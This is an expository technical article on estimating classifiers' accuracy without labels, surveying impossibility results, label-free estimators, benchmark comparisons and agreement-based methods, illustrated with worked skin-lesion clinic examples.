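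Without the symmetry assumption, there is one equation with two unknown rates, and Donmez and colleagues show that the accuracy is not identifiable. Knowing the class share still narrows the range. Let c be the fraction of all lesions that are both malignant and flagged. In the general clinic, c is between 0% and 10% and the accuracy is 0.63 + 2c, so the accuracy lies between 63% and 83%. In the referral clinic, where half the lesions are malignant and the classifier flags 55%, the same reasoning gives a range of 5% to 95%. A known class share can therefore narrow the range a lot when one class is rare, but very little when the classes are balanced.

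A second population with a different class share can supply the missing equation. Suppose both clinics know their shares and the classifier's two rates are the same in both. With T for the true-positive rate and F for the false-positive rate,

- general clinic: 0.1 × T + 0.9 × F = 0.27
- referral clinic: 0.5 × T + 0.5 × F = 0.55

The solution is T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, which gives accuracies of 81% and 85%. The calculation requires no biopsies from either clinic, but it does require knowing how common malignant lesions are among each clinic's patients. National disease statistics may not provide those rates, since people who visit a skin clinic are not a random sample of the population.

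### Why no method works for every change

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) study which assumptions guarantee that a learner can find a good classifier for a target population, given labelled examples from a source population and unlabelled examples from the target.

One of their constructions uses evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones, which are all labelled 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Both worlds satisfy covariate shift, because no point occurs in both the source and the target, so no point's label changes. The source and target also have almost the same distribution, since any stretch of the line contains about the same share of each. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart, and any classifier's target error rates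 in them add up to 1, so whichever classifier it picks must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

The same construction limits accuracy estimates. A classifier with accuracy a in one world has accuracy 1 − a in the other, so any single estimate is off by at least |a − 1/2| in one of them. For a program that always answers 0, this minimum error is 50 percentage points.

Overlap doesn't fully solve this problem. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the source could include the even-numbered points with a tiny probability. Covariate shift would then determine their labels, but a labelled sample of ordinary size would probably contain none of them. Ben-David and Urner find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the two populations are related, the number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs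 grows. This matters for photographs because no two are identical. A clinic that relies on covariate shift also has to assume that similar photographs have similar label probabilities.

Reweighting can also do great harm when the covariate shift assumption is false. In another example, the source points on a line are labelled 1, except in a short stretch near the right end, where they are labelled 0. The target points all come from the final stretch, to the right of the 0s, where the source labels are 1 again. Reweighting leads the learner to label every point 1, with an estimated accuracy of 100%. If the target labels are in fact 0, this classifier is wrong on every target point. A learner that ignored the unlabelled data and used a single cutoff, with 1 to the left and 0 to the right, would have labelled them all correctly.

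Ben-David and colleagues cite an earlier bound on how much the error rate of any classifier in a given family can change between two populations. The change is at most the distance between the input distributions, by a measure that can be estimated without labels, plus the lowest total error that any one classifier in the family achieves on both populations. If both terms are small, the old accuracy is a good guide to the new one, whether or not covariate shift holds. But estimating the second term requires target labels. In the example with odd and even points, the distance is tiny in both worlds, while the lowest total error is close to 1 in one of them and 0 in the other.

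Garg and colleagues consider the case where the source distribution and the target inputs are known perfectly. Their Proposition 1 states that the accuracy of every classifier is then identifiable if and only if this information and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one posterior for the target.

If only one posterior is possible, the average probability it gives to the classifier's labels is the accuracy, as above. If two different posteriors are possible, some classifier's accuracy can't be determined from the data. One such classifier picks, wherever the posteriors differ, a label that is more probable under the second than under the first. It is more accurate if the second posterior is correct, and the data can't determine which one is. For example, suppose the first posterior gives half of the photographs a 70% chance of being malignant, the second gives them a 40%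 chance, and the two agree on the rest. A classifier that calls that half benign is right on 30% of them if the first posterior is correct and 60% if the second is, so its overall accuracy differs by 15 percentage points.

The proposition rules out a method that works for every classifier, but it allows methods that use facts about a particular one. For example, a clinic that knows 10% of its lesions are malignant also knows that a program that calls everything benign is 90% accurate, even though the clinic doesn't know the posterior for any photograph. Donmez and colleagues' method doesn't identify posteriors either.

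Garg and colleagues summarise the result by saying that identifying accuracy is as hard as identifying the optimal predictor. In one respect it is harder, because identifying the optimal predictor only requires knowing which label is most likely for each input. If that label always has a probability of 60% in one world and 90% in another, the optimal predictor is the same in both, but its accuracy differs.

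They also conclude that no single method can work under both covariate shift and label shift, for the reason the two clinics illustrate. Their example has two classes with overlapping bell curves, and for most classifiers the two assumptions imply different error rates, which is enough to support the conclusion. They claim that the rates differ for every classifier, but the proof has a sign error. If the source classes are equally common and the classifier puts its cutoff halfway between the curves, both assumptions give the same error rate.

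### Changes in both inputs and labels

Later work extends these results to other goals and more flexible assumptions. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. The set should contain the correct label in, say, 90% of cases within every class.

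Suppose all malignant lesions have irregular borders in one world, but some have regular borders in another, and the photographs are the same in both. To include the correct label 90% of the time in the second world, the program may have to list "malignant" for many lesions with regular borders, which would be unnecessary in the first. Listing every label would always be safe, but it wouldn't tell a doctor anything. Han and colleagues prove that, in pairs of worlds like this, any rule that reaches 90% in both without target labels returns larger sets than necessary in one of them.

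Their result doesn't apply if covariate shift, label shift or some other assumption links the two populations. They also point to research that provides guarantees when the source and target samples pass a test designed for the problem. But a test that uses only unlabelled target inputs can't detect a change in the labels of those inputs, so such guarantees still need an assumption about the labels.

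*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) examines a family of distribution changes that includes both covariate shift and label shift. Each change multiplies the source probability of every input-label pair by a factor that can depend on both the input and the label. The method looks for factors that reproduce the observed distribution of target inputs.

In the example with two clinics, one factor for irregular borders and another for malignant lesions would cover both kinds of shift. But the only observation is that 55% of the new lesions are irregular, and infinitely many pairs of factors would produce that percentage. More detailed inputs can narrow the choice. Choi warns that even then, very different changes can produce input distributions that are hard to tell apart with a realistic amount of data.

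Choi tested the method on prediction sets for numerical outcomes and classes. One version used the estimated factors only to reweight the old labelled cases, and another also used them to adjust the program's probabilities. In a simulation where the assumptions held and the inputs were informative about the change, the adjustment made the sets for numerical outcomes about 30% shorter on average, and they still contained the correct answer about as often as intended. In other simulations, the adjustment made the sets miss the correct answer much more often, and on real data it had no consistent benefit. How to decide when to use the adjustment, given only old labels and new inputs, remains an open problem.

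## How well do label-free accuracy estimates work when the data change?

The best label-free methods estimate a classifier's accuracy to within a few percentage points on many standard tests, but are off by 10 or 20 points on others. Each method relies on a pattern that held in earlier data, and it fails when the new data don't follow that pattern.

### Four estimates from the same confidences

Suppose a program classified 1,000 labelled lesions at its old hospital. It was 95% confident in 800 of its answers and got 720 of those right. It was 60% confident in the other 200 and got 80 of those right. So its accuracy was 80%, and its average confidence was 88%. At a new hospital, where the lesions are unlabelled, it is 95% confident in 600 of 1,000 answers and 60% confident in the other 400.

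There are at least four ways to turn these numbers into an accuracy estimate.

- Average confidence takes the confidences at face value. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 81%.
- Difference of confidences starts from the old accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence. The estimate is 80% − (88% − 81%) = 73%.
- Reweighting by confidence assumes that answers with a given confidence are right as often as before. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%.
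- Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, looks for a threshold such that the share of old answers above it equals the old accuracy. Any threshold between 60% and 95% works here, because 80% of the old answers are above it and 80% of the old answers were right. At the new hospital, 60% of answers are above the threshold, so the estimate is 60%.

ATC's estimate can be correct even when some answers above the threshold are wrong, because right answers below it can offset them. At the old hospital, there were 80 of each. The new estimate is correct if the two numbers are equal again.

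For each estimate, there is a world in which it is correct.

| Correct estimate | Right, of 600 confident answers | Right, of 400 unsure answers | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 570 | 240 | 81% |
| Difference of confidences | 550 | 180 | 73% |
| Reweighting | 540 | 160 | 70% |
| ATC | 520 | 80 | 60% |
| None of them | 320 | 80 | 40% |

Every row has the same photographs, answers and confidences. The last row differs from the ATC row only in the correct labels of 200 lesions that the program classified confidently. This difference lowers accuracy by 20 points but changes none of the four estimates.

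Garg and colleagues compared these methods on real data. The table gives each method's average error, in percentage points, after they calibrated each classifier on labelled data from the old distribution.

| Data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Reweighting | ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photos, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet photos, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
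| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews (text) | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 11.4 |

ATC did best in every row. One likely reason is that classifiers tend to become more overconfident on unfamiliar data, and ATC often gives a lower estimate than the other methods. But its error nearly tripled when the test images showed kinds of animal missing from the training data, and the error reached 18 points on a similar dataset of non-living things.

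The only case in which Garg and colleagues could prove that ATC works is a simple model where a classifier uses one feature that always indicates the label and another that is only correlated with it. ATC estimates accuracy exactly in this model, however much that correlation changes, but it overestimates accuracy if the range of the reliable feature shrinks.

Another confidence method, optimal transport, uses the mix of classes in the old data. It calculates how much probability would have to move between classes for the program's predictions to match that mix, and takes this amount as the error rate. Suppose half of the old lesions were malignant, and the program predicts with complete certainty that 70% of the new ones are malignant and the rest benign. To match the old mix, 20% of the predictions would have to move from malignant to benign, so the estimated error is 20%. But if 70% of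 the new lesions really are malignant, the true error could be zero.

### Learning from altered data

Deng and Zheng trained regression models to predict a classifier's accuracy on changed data from statistics of the image features. To train the models, they made thousands of altered datasets from labelled images by replacing the backgrounds and applying random combinations of changes, such as rotating the images or adjusting their brightness. The altered images kept their labels, so Deng and Zheng could measure the classifier's accuracy on every dataset.

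They tested two regression models on five real datasets.

| Test data | True accuracy | Linear regression | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (photos) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech (photos) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The linear model used only the distance between the features of the new images and those of the training images. It did badly on Caltech, whose plain backgrounds make the images unlike the training images but easier to classify. The neural network had more information about the features and did better.

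Both models rely on real changes resembling the artificial ones. The artificial changes don't affect the labels, since a rotated bird is still a bird, so the models also rely on the connection between images and labels staying the same. If a hospital's photographs have the same feature statistics as an altered dataset on which the classifier was 90% accurate, the estimate will be about 90% whatever the correct diagnoses are. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that if the new images belonged to entirely different classes, their models would still produce an estimate, and it would be clearly wrong.

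Garg and colleagues found a less extreme failure. They fitted a regression to difference-of-confidences estimates, using labelled data on familiar kinds of animal, and applied it to new kinds. The regression reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without a regression.

*Learning to Evaluate*, a recent method of the same general type, compares descriptions of a model's behaviour on its training data and on the new data. It aims to give a prediction interval as well as an estimate of accuracy. The interval could show users the ordinary uncertainty in the estimate, but it can't be relied on to contain the true accuracy when the data change in ways unlike anything the method learned from.

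### Disagreement between models

Training usually involves some randomness, so two copies of a classifier trained on the same data can give different answers. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the rate at which such copies disagreed was close to their error rate.

They proved that the error rate and the disagreement rate are equal on average if the copies are calibrated as a group. Suppose 80% of the copies call each lesion in some set malignant. If the copies are calibrated, 80% of those lesions are malignant, so a random copy is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, and two random copies disagree with the same probability. If only half of the lesions are malignant, two random copies still disagree 32% of the time, but a random copy is wrong 50% of the time.

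Kirsch and Gal (2022) showed in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when people most need a reliable estimate. In Garg and colleagues' tests, estimates based on disagreement between copies differed from the true error by 6.2 points on natural changes to ImageNet and by 17.9 points on Amazon reviews.

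Other methods compare the classifier with models that should be better suited to the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes one such method, by Jiefeng Chen and colleagues (2021). It trains a set of check models on their own predictions to improve them, then uses their answers in place of the missing labels. This works if the check models are right where the classifier is wrong, but it overestimates the classifier's accuracy if they make the same mistakes.

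Baek and colleagues' own method uses many different neural networks. On many datasets, if each network's accuracy on the new data is plotted against its accuracy on the old data, the points fall close to a straight line after a transformation that stretches values near 0% and 100%. They noticed that the rates of agreement between pairs of networks, plotted the same way, fall close to almost the same line. Calculating agreement doesn't require labels, so they use the agreement line to estimate accuracy on the new data.

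1. Calculate how often each pair of networks agrees on the old data and on the new data.
2. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Put a network's old accuracy into the same formula to estimate its new accuracy.

On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of a standard image dataset, the agreement line overestimates the new accuracy of a network with 95% old accuracy by about 4 points. The agreement line (a = 0.839, b = −0.226) predicts 87.6%, while the line fitted to the true accuracies (a = 0.768, b = −0.287) gives 83.6%.

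Of the eight datasets on which the agreements fell close to a line, this one had the least accurate estimates. On the other seven, a refined version of the method had average errors of about 2 points or less. Agreement didn't follow a line on Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals) or iWildCam (wildlife photographs from different cameras), and the errors there were 5.5 and 5.0 points. ATC had errors of about 12 points on both, but plain average confidence did slightly better than the new method on iWildCam, with an error of 4.5 points.

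Anyone using the method can check whether the agreements fall on a line. This check is useful, but a good fit doesn't prove that the accuracies follow the same line. If the correct label of every new image were one that none of the networks had chosen, the agreements would be unchanged, but every network's accuracy would be zero. The connection between the agreement line and the accuracy line is an empirical regularity, and Baek and colleagues found that it held for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier.

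### A bound instead of an estimate

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, try to limit how bad a classifier's accuracy could be. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. Their bound is

new error ≤ old error + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data) + sampling allowance.

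Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of the old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of the old data and 45% of the new. Without the sampling allowance, the bound on the new error is 10% + 45% − 5% = 50%. With 1,000 items from each dataset and a 1% chance that the bound fails, the allowance is 10.7 points, so the accuracy on the new data should be at least 39%. With 10,000 items from each, it should be at least 47%.

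The bound assumes that the classifier's error doesn't increase by more than its disagreement with the critic does. This may not hold, because the critic is a simple linear function of the classifier's outputs or internal features. If the correct labels follow a pattern that no such function can reproduce, the accuracy can be lower than the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself.

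Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets. Their table leaves out classifiers whose training had made old and new data hard to tell apart, because they expected the assumption to fail for those.

| Method | Average error (points) | Accuracy not overestimated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% of cases |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
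| Optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% |
| Critic's bound | 15.0 | 99% |
| Bound without sampling allowance | 8.3 | 76% |

ATC overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points. The older methods' overestimates tended to grow as the true accuracy fell. The critic's bound was less precise but almost always held, though for the classifiers left out of the table it held in only 75% of cases.

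*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that with more than two classes, the objective Rosenfeld and Garg use to train the critic can miss the greatest possible disagreement, even with unlimited data. The objective compares the critic's score for the classifier's label with the average score of the other labels, but the critic disagrees whenever any one of them scores higher. If the critic finds too little disagreement, the bound on the error can be too low.

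Marchant and colleagues proposed a corrected objective and compared it with the original on 130 combinations of classifier and dataset. The corrected objective found at least as much disagreement in almost 80% of them. But when they set the allowed chance of failure very low, the bounds failed more often than they should have under both objectives. This may be partly because their tests included some of the training methods that Rosenfeld and Garg had expected to cause trouble.

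### Larger and more recent comparisons

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these comparisons, with 10 methods, 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. It measured whether each method ranked models in the right order. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The last column below gives the number of methods with a correlation above 0.7.

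| Dataset and change | ATC | Agreement on the line | Optimal transport with threshold | Methods above 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photos | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
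| CelebA, faces of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert, X-rays of one patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which researchers had also tested most often. On the medical datasets, some rankings were nearly backwards, so a hospital using them to choose a program could have picked one of the worst. Baek and colleagues' check would have given a warning on Camelyon17, because the agreements there don't fall on a line.

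On CelebA, a classifier's confident mistakes can mislead these methods. Most blond people in the training images are women, so classifiers learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label blond men as not blond. The test images also all show blond men, so they have the same correct label, which violates optimal transport's assumption about the mix of classes. Someone who knew they were all blond could calculate the accuracy exactly by counting how often the classifier predicts "blond".

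These are rank correlations, so they don't measure the size of the errors in estimated accuracy. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a perfect correlation. Yu and colleagues' comparison also includes 27 image datasets but only two text datasets, so it provides little evidence about how well the methods would work for current language models.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates language models' confidence and tests it on questions in other languages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 percentage points, compared with 14 for the models' own token probabilities. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than this gap, so using the calibrated confidence to estimate accuracy would give an error of at most 8 points on average. But one version of the method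 that did well on familiar data did worse than the token probabilities when it was transferred from one set of maths problems to another.

Many evaluations now use one language model to judge another's answers. In a simulation, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) kept the accuracy on new questions at 50% and varied the accuracy on the labelled calibration questions from 25% to 75%. Most estimators became biased, but one that corrected for how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones stayed unbiased. The simulation kept those two rates the same for calibration and new questions, which is a form of the label shift assumption. If wrong answers to the new questions were more persuasive, the judge would accept more of them and the correction would fail too.

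Deployed systems often face several changes at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that common estimators assume covariate shift, and studies cases where the population changes while the data also develop faults. For example, a clinic might start seeing older patients just as a new camera distorts the colours in its photographs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports better results on a narrower monitoring problem. Its optimal-transport estimates mostly stayed within 10 percentage points of the true error rate and were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of the detector's predictions.

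*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods are weak because they get all their evidence from the model they are evaluating. Its method adds a general-purpose foundation model as a second source of evidence. This should help when the original model has a bias that the foundation model lacks, but both models could still make the same mistakes.

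### Are real changes more limited than the theory allows?

The impossibility theorems rule out a method that works for every possible change. The benchmarks contain only some of these changes, so a method can do well on them without contradicting the theorems. For example, adding fog to a photograph of a dog doesn't change the label or the mix of classes, and people who collect a new version of ImageNet try to follow the original procedure.

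The results fit this explanation. Yu and colleagues suggest that most methods succeeded on NICO++ because its new backgrounds mainly cause covariate shift.

In defense of label-free estimates, Rosenfeld and Garg argue that nobody chooses the correct labels to make a particular classifier look bad. They note that the worst possible labels would give an accuracy of 0%, which doesn't happen in practice. They think it is more reasonable to expect the true labels to follow a fairly simple rule that also fits the old data.

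One bound on accuracy held in 99% of the cases where it was expected to, including some with large drops in accuracy. Baek and colleagues found the same linear pattern in newly collected photographs, satellite images and corrupted images. These results would be surprising if labels could change arbitrarily. But they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because researchers tested many models on the same few datasets.

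An estimate can be badly wrong even when the labels are not the worst possible. ATC's estimate was off by 12 points on Camelyon17, though nobody chose that dataset's labels to make the classifiers do badly. Rosenfeld and Garg say that using an estimator because it worked in past experiments means assuming that its hidden conditions will also hold for future changes in the data.

Some changes also barely affect the inputs. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines changes in variables that a model can't recover from the text. For example, customers who write "fine" in a review might give three stars in one country and five in another. A program that predicts ratings from the text would have the same input and the same confidence in both countries.

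People sometimes choose inputs to fool a classifier. Spammers, for example, rewrite their messages until they get past a filter, so the messages that arrive are the ones it handles badly. ImageNet-A imitates this selection by including only images that a strong classifier got wrong. Only one of the ten methods in Yu and colleagues' comparison had a rank correlation above 0.7 on ImageNet-A.

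## Can classifiers be graded by how often they agree?

If several classifiers judge the same items and make independent errors, their answers alone can reveal how accurate each one is. This usually requires at least three classifiers and some reason to think they do better than chance. If the errors are not independent, the same answers are consistent with very different accuracies, and even with the opposite ranking of the classifiers.

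### Three classifiers with independent errors

Suppose a hospital runs three programs that label lesions benign or malignant. Their accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but the hospital doesn't know this. Assume for now that each program is equally accurate on both classes and that the programs' errors are independent.

Two programs agree if both are right or both are wrong, because with two labels there is only one wrong answer. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, their agreement rate is

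a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Programs 1 and 2 therefore agree on 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% of lesions, programs 1 and 3 on 66%, and programs 2 and 3 on 62%. The hospital can measure these rates without any biopsies. To get back to the accuracies, it helps to rewrite the formula as

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The left-hand side is 0.48 for programs 1 and 2, 0.32 for 1 and 3, and 0.24 for 2 and 3. Multiplying the two values that involve program 1 and dividing by the other one gives

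(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or −0.8, which gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The lower accuracies are what the classifiers would have if every correct label were swapped, which would make every right answer wrong but leave the agreement rates the same.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) gives this solution and rules out the swapped world by assuming that every classifier is better than chance. Since the swap turns each accuracy p into 1 − p, a weaker assumption is enough: either that one particular program is better than chance, or that most of them are. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) assumes the latter. It is usually reasonable to assume that a program is better than chance if it did well elsewhere.

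Agreement rates are also hard to use when the programs are only slightly better than chance. If all three were 55% accurate, each pair would agree on 50.5% of lesions, compared with 50% for coin flips. With 1,000 lesions, the standard error of an agreement rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so the hospital couldn't tell the two apart.

### A world where program 3 is always right

If the programs' errors need not be independent, program 3 could always be right. The table compares this case with the original one for 1,000 lesions. The programs' outputs are identical in both.

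| Outputs | Lesions | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, program 3 always right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three agree | 510 | 504 | 510 |
| 1 and 2 agree, 3 differs | 230 | 216 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 agree, 2 differs | 150 | 126 | 150 |
| 2 and 3 agree, 1 differs | 110 | 56 | 110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 902 | 770 |

In the new world, each program's accuracy is how often it agrees with program 3, so program 1 is right on 66% of lesions, program 2 on 62% and program 3 on 100%. The ranking of programs 1 and 3 has reversed, and majority vote's accuracy has fallen from 90.2% to 77%.

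The errors in this world are not independent. Programs 1 and 2 are wrong on 34% and 38% of lesions, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 13%, but both are wrong on 23%. This could happen if both programs learned the same misleading cue from similar training photographs. The hospital can't detect this dependence from the outputs, because it can't tell whether two programs that agree are both right or both wrong.

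More photographs wouldn't help, and more programs wouldn't rule out this kind of world either, since any one of them could be the one that is always right. (The outputs do rule out some combinations of accuracies without assuming independence.)

### When error rates differ by class

Many classifiers do better on one class than the other, and the simple formula can then fail even if errors are independent within each class. Suppose 10% of lesions are malignant, and three programs each flag 20% of the malignant lesions and 1% of the benign ones. Each program is 91.1% accurate. But each pair agrees on 95.0% of lesions, partly because both programs often miss the same cancers, so the formula overestimates their accuracy at 97.4%.

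A better model gives each classifier two unknown rates, the share of malignant lesions it flags and the share of benign lesions it flags. It assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one classifier's output carries no information about another's. With N classifiers, the model has 2N + 1 unknowns, which are the 2N rates and the share of all lesions that are malignant.

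The classifiers can produce 2ᴺ combinations of outputs. Their frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply 2ᴺ − 1 independent numbers.

| Classifiers | Numbers from the data | Unknowns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

At least three classifiers are needed. Three can still be too few, because a program that flags malignant and benign lesions equally often contributes no information about the labels. The hospital also still needs a reason to reject the swapped solution.

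With four classifiers, the hospital has 15 frequencies and only nine unknowns, so it can check the model. If no values of the unknowns reproduce the frequencies, the errors are not conditionally independent. But a good fit doesn't prove that they are, because any set of outputs is also consistent with one classifier always being right.

### Expectation-maximisation

Dawid and Skene proposed this kind of model in 1979 to estimate the error rates of several observers. If we knew the correct labels, we could easily calculate the error rates, and if we knew the error rates, we could calculate how probable each label is. They used expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

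1. Guess the labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Calculate each classifier's error rates and the share of each class as if the guesses were correct.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Recalculate the error rates and class shares, weighting each possible label by its probability, and return to step 3.

For the 1,000 lesions in the table above, with equally common classes and each program equally accurate on both, treating the majority's answers as correct gives the programs accuracies of 89%, 85% and 77%. One round of steps 3 and 4 changes the estimates to 87.8%, 82.4% and 72.4%, and further rounds bring them towards 90%, 80% and 70%. If we instead start from the opposite of the majority's answers, the estimates approach 10%, 20% and 30%. EM would give the same results in the world where program 3 is always right, because the programs' outputs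 are the same in that world.

Each round of EM makes the observed outputs at least as probable under the model as before. However, Jaffe and colleagues point out that EM may stop at a solution that is better than those close to it but not the best overall, so the starting guess can matter.

### Two tests in two populations

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test without a gold standard, a reference test that is always right. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) describes how to apply medical researchers' solutions to classifiers.

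Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* that two tests can be enough if people from two populations take both. Each population supplies three frequencies, so there are six in total to estimate six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people with the disease in each population.

For example, suppose both clinics run two programs. Program 1, the crude classifier from the general clinic, flags 90% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones. Program 2 flags 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones.

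| | General clinic | Referral clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program 1 flags | 27% | 55% |
| Program 2 flags | 26% | 50% |
| Both flag | 10.8% | 38% |

If the two programs' flags were unrelated, both programs would flag 0.27 × 0.26 = 7.02% of lesions in the general clinic. The actual figure is 3.78 percentage points higher, so the covariance of their flags is 0.0378. In the referral clinic the covariance is 0.105. Since the programs' errors are independent given the true label, the covariance arises entirely because both programs' flags depend on that label.

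Hui and Walter estimated the unknowns by maximum likelihood, but Hanada and Futami (2026) give a direct solution in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. Let T and F be the shares of malignant and benign lesions that program 1 flags, and let d = T − F. Between the clinics, program 1's flag rate rises by 28 points and program 2's by 24, so program 1's d is 7/6 of program 2's. Multiplying each covariance by 7/6 gives two equations for program 1:

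- general clinic: (0.27 − F)(T − 0.27) = 0.0441
- referral clinic: (0.55 − F)(T − 0.55) = 0.1225

If program 1 is better than chance, the only solution is T = 0.9 and F = 0.2. The shares of malignant lesions are then (0.27 − 0.2)/0.7 = 10% and (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 50%. The clinics had to know these shares in advance when they had one program, but with two they don't.

The method still assumes that the disease is more common in one population than in the other, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the tests are conditionally independent. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), a veterinary article, examines these assumptions. Equal error rates are doubtful if the referral clinic gets the harder cases. If the disease is almost equally common in both populations, the equations are nearly identical, and small sampling errors can greatly change the result.

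### The covariance method

With three or more programs, one clinic is enough. Suppose the general clinic adds program 3, which flags 70% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones. If π is the share of malignant lesions, the covariance of programs 1 and 2 is

C₁₂ = π(1 − π) × d₁ × d₂,

and the same formula holds for the other pairs. The covariances are 0.0378 for programs 1 and 2, 0.0315 for 1 and 3, and 0.0270 for 2 and 3. Dividing one by another cancels π, so d₁, d₂ and d₃ must be in the ratio 7 to 6 to 5. A program's balanced accuracy is (1 + d)/2, so these ratios are enough to rank the programs.

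*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) extends this idea to any number of classifiers. It arranges the covariances in a matrix. Each off-diagonal entry is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier in the pair, and each number is proportional to that classifier's value of d. The method estimates these numbers from all the pairs at once and uses them to rank the classifiers.

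Jaffe and colleagues go further and recover the error rates. One of their methods uses a triple covariance, M. For each lesion, take each program's output (1 if it flags the lesion and 0 if not), subtract that program's flag rate, and multiply the three results. M is the average of these products, and

M = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × d₁ × d₂ × d₃.

In the example, M is 0.01512. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances cancels every d:

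M / √(C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π)) = 2.67.

The solution is π = 0.1. The covariances then give d₁ = 0.7, so program 1 must flag 0.27 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 20% of benign lesions and 90% of malignant ones. Its accuracy is 81%.

Jaffe and colleagues proved that the errors in these estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled items. They also used the estimated error rates to weight the classifiers' votes. In a test on 19,000 records of gamma rays and background signals, they trained each of ten classifiers on 200 labelled records. Their weighted vote had a balanced accuracy about 2 points higher than the 2013 method's, and both did significantly better than majority vote. They got similar results on four other datasets, although the classifiers' errors were not exactly independent.

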